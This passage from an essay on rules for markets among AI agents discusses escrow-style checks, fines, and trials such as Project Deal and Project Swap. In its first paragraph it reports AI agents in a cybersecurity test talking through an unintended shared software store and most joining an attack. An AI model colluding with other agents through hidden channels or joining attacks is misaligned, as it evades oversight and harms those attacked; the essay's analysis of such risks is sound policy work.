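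Results about the rules themselves should hold for longer. If a payment can't go through until both sides have delivered, an agent can't cheat by withholding delivery, whatever model it runs on. Mediators and refused actions succeeded because of this kind of check, so their success is likely to carry over wherever someone can build the same check. The main doubt is whether agents can get round it. In the simulations, they could use only the actions the researchers gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test communicated through a shared software store that nobody had intended for that purpose, and most of those active there joined an attack.

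A penalty may also work differently outside a game. The simulated agents lost points that their instructions told them to collect. A deployed agent that pays a fine usually loses its owner's money, and may have no instructions about fines. The fine would then deter violations only if the owner changed the agent's instructions or replaced the agent. This is a reason to make owners liable, at least while they control their agents.

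There is less evidence from trade between agents that act for real people. In Anthropic's Project Deal, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real goods for 69 of the company's employees and completed 186 deals. The trial shows that agents can complete ordinary trades, but it is little evidence of whether they would keep promises between strangers, because colleagues trading within one company have reputations to protect and an employer to complain to.

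The people whose agents ran on stronger models got better results, and those with weaker agents didn't notice they had done worse. A more controlled follow-up, Project Swap, found that the choice of model affected negotiation outcomes more than the user's instructions did. Buchanan's test of agreement is less reliable when an agent does the agreeing and its owner can't tell a good deal from a poor one. Such an owner won't go to court or switch to another provider. A market could at least help owners notice a poor deal by showing them what similar goods had sold for.
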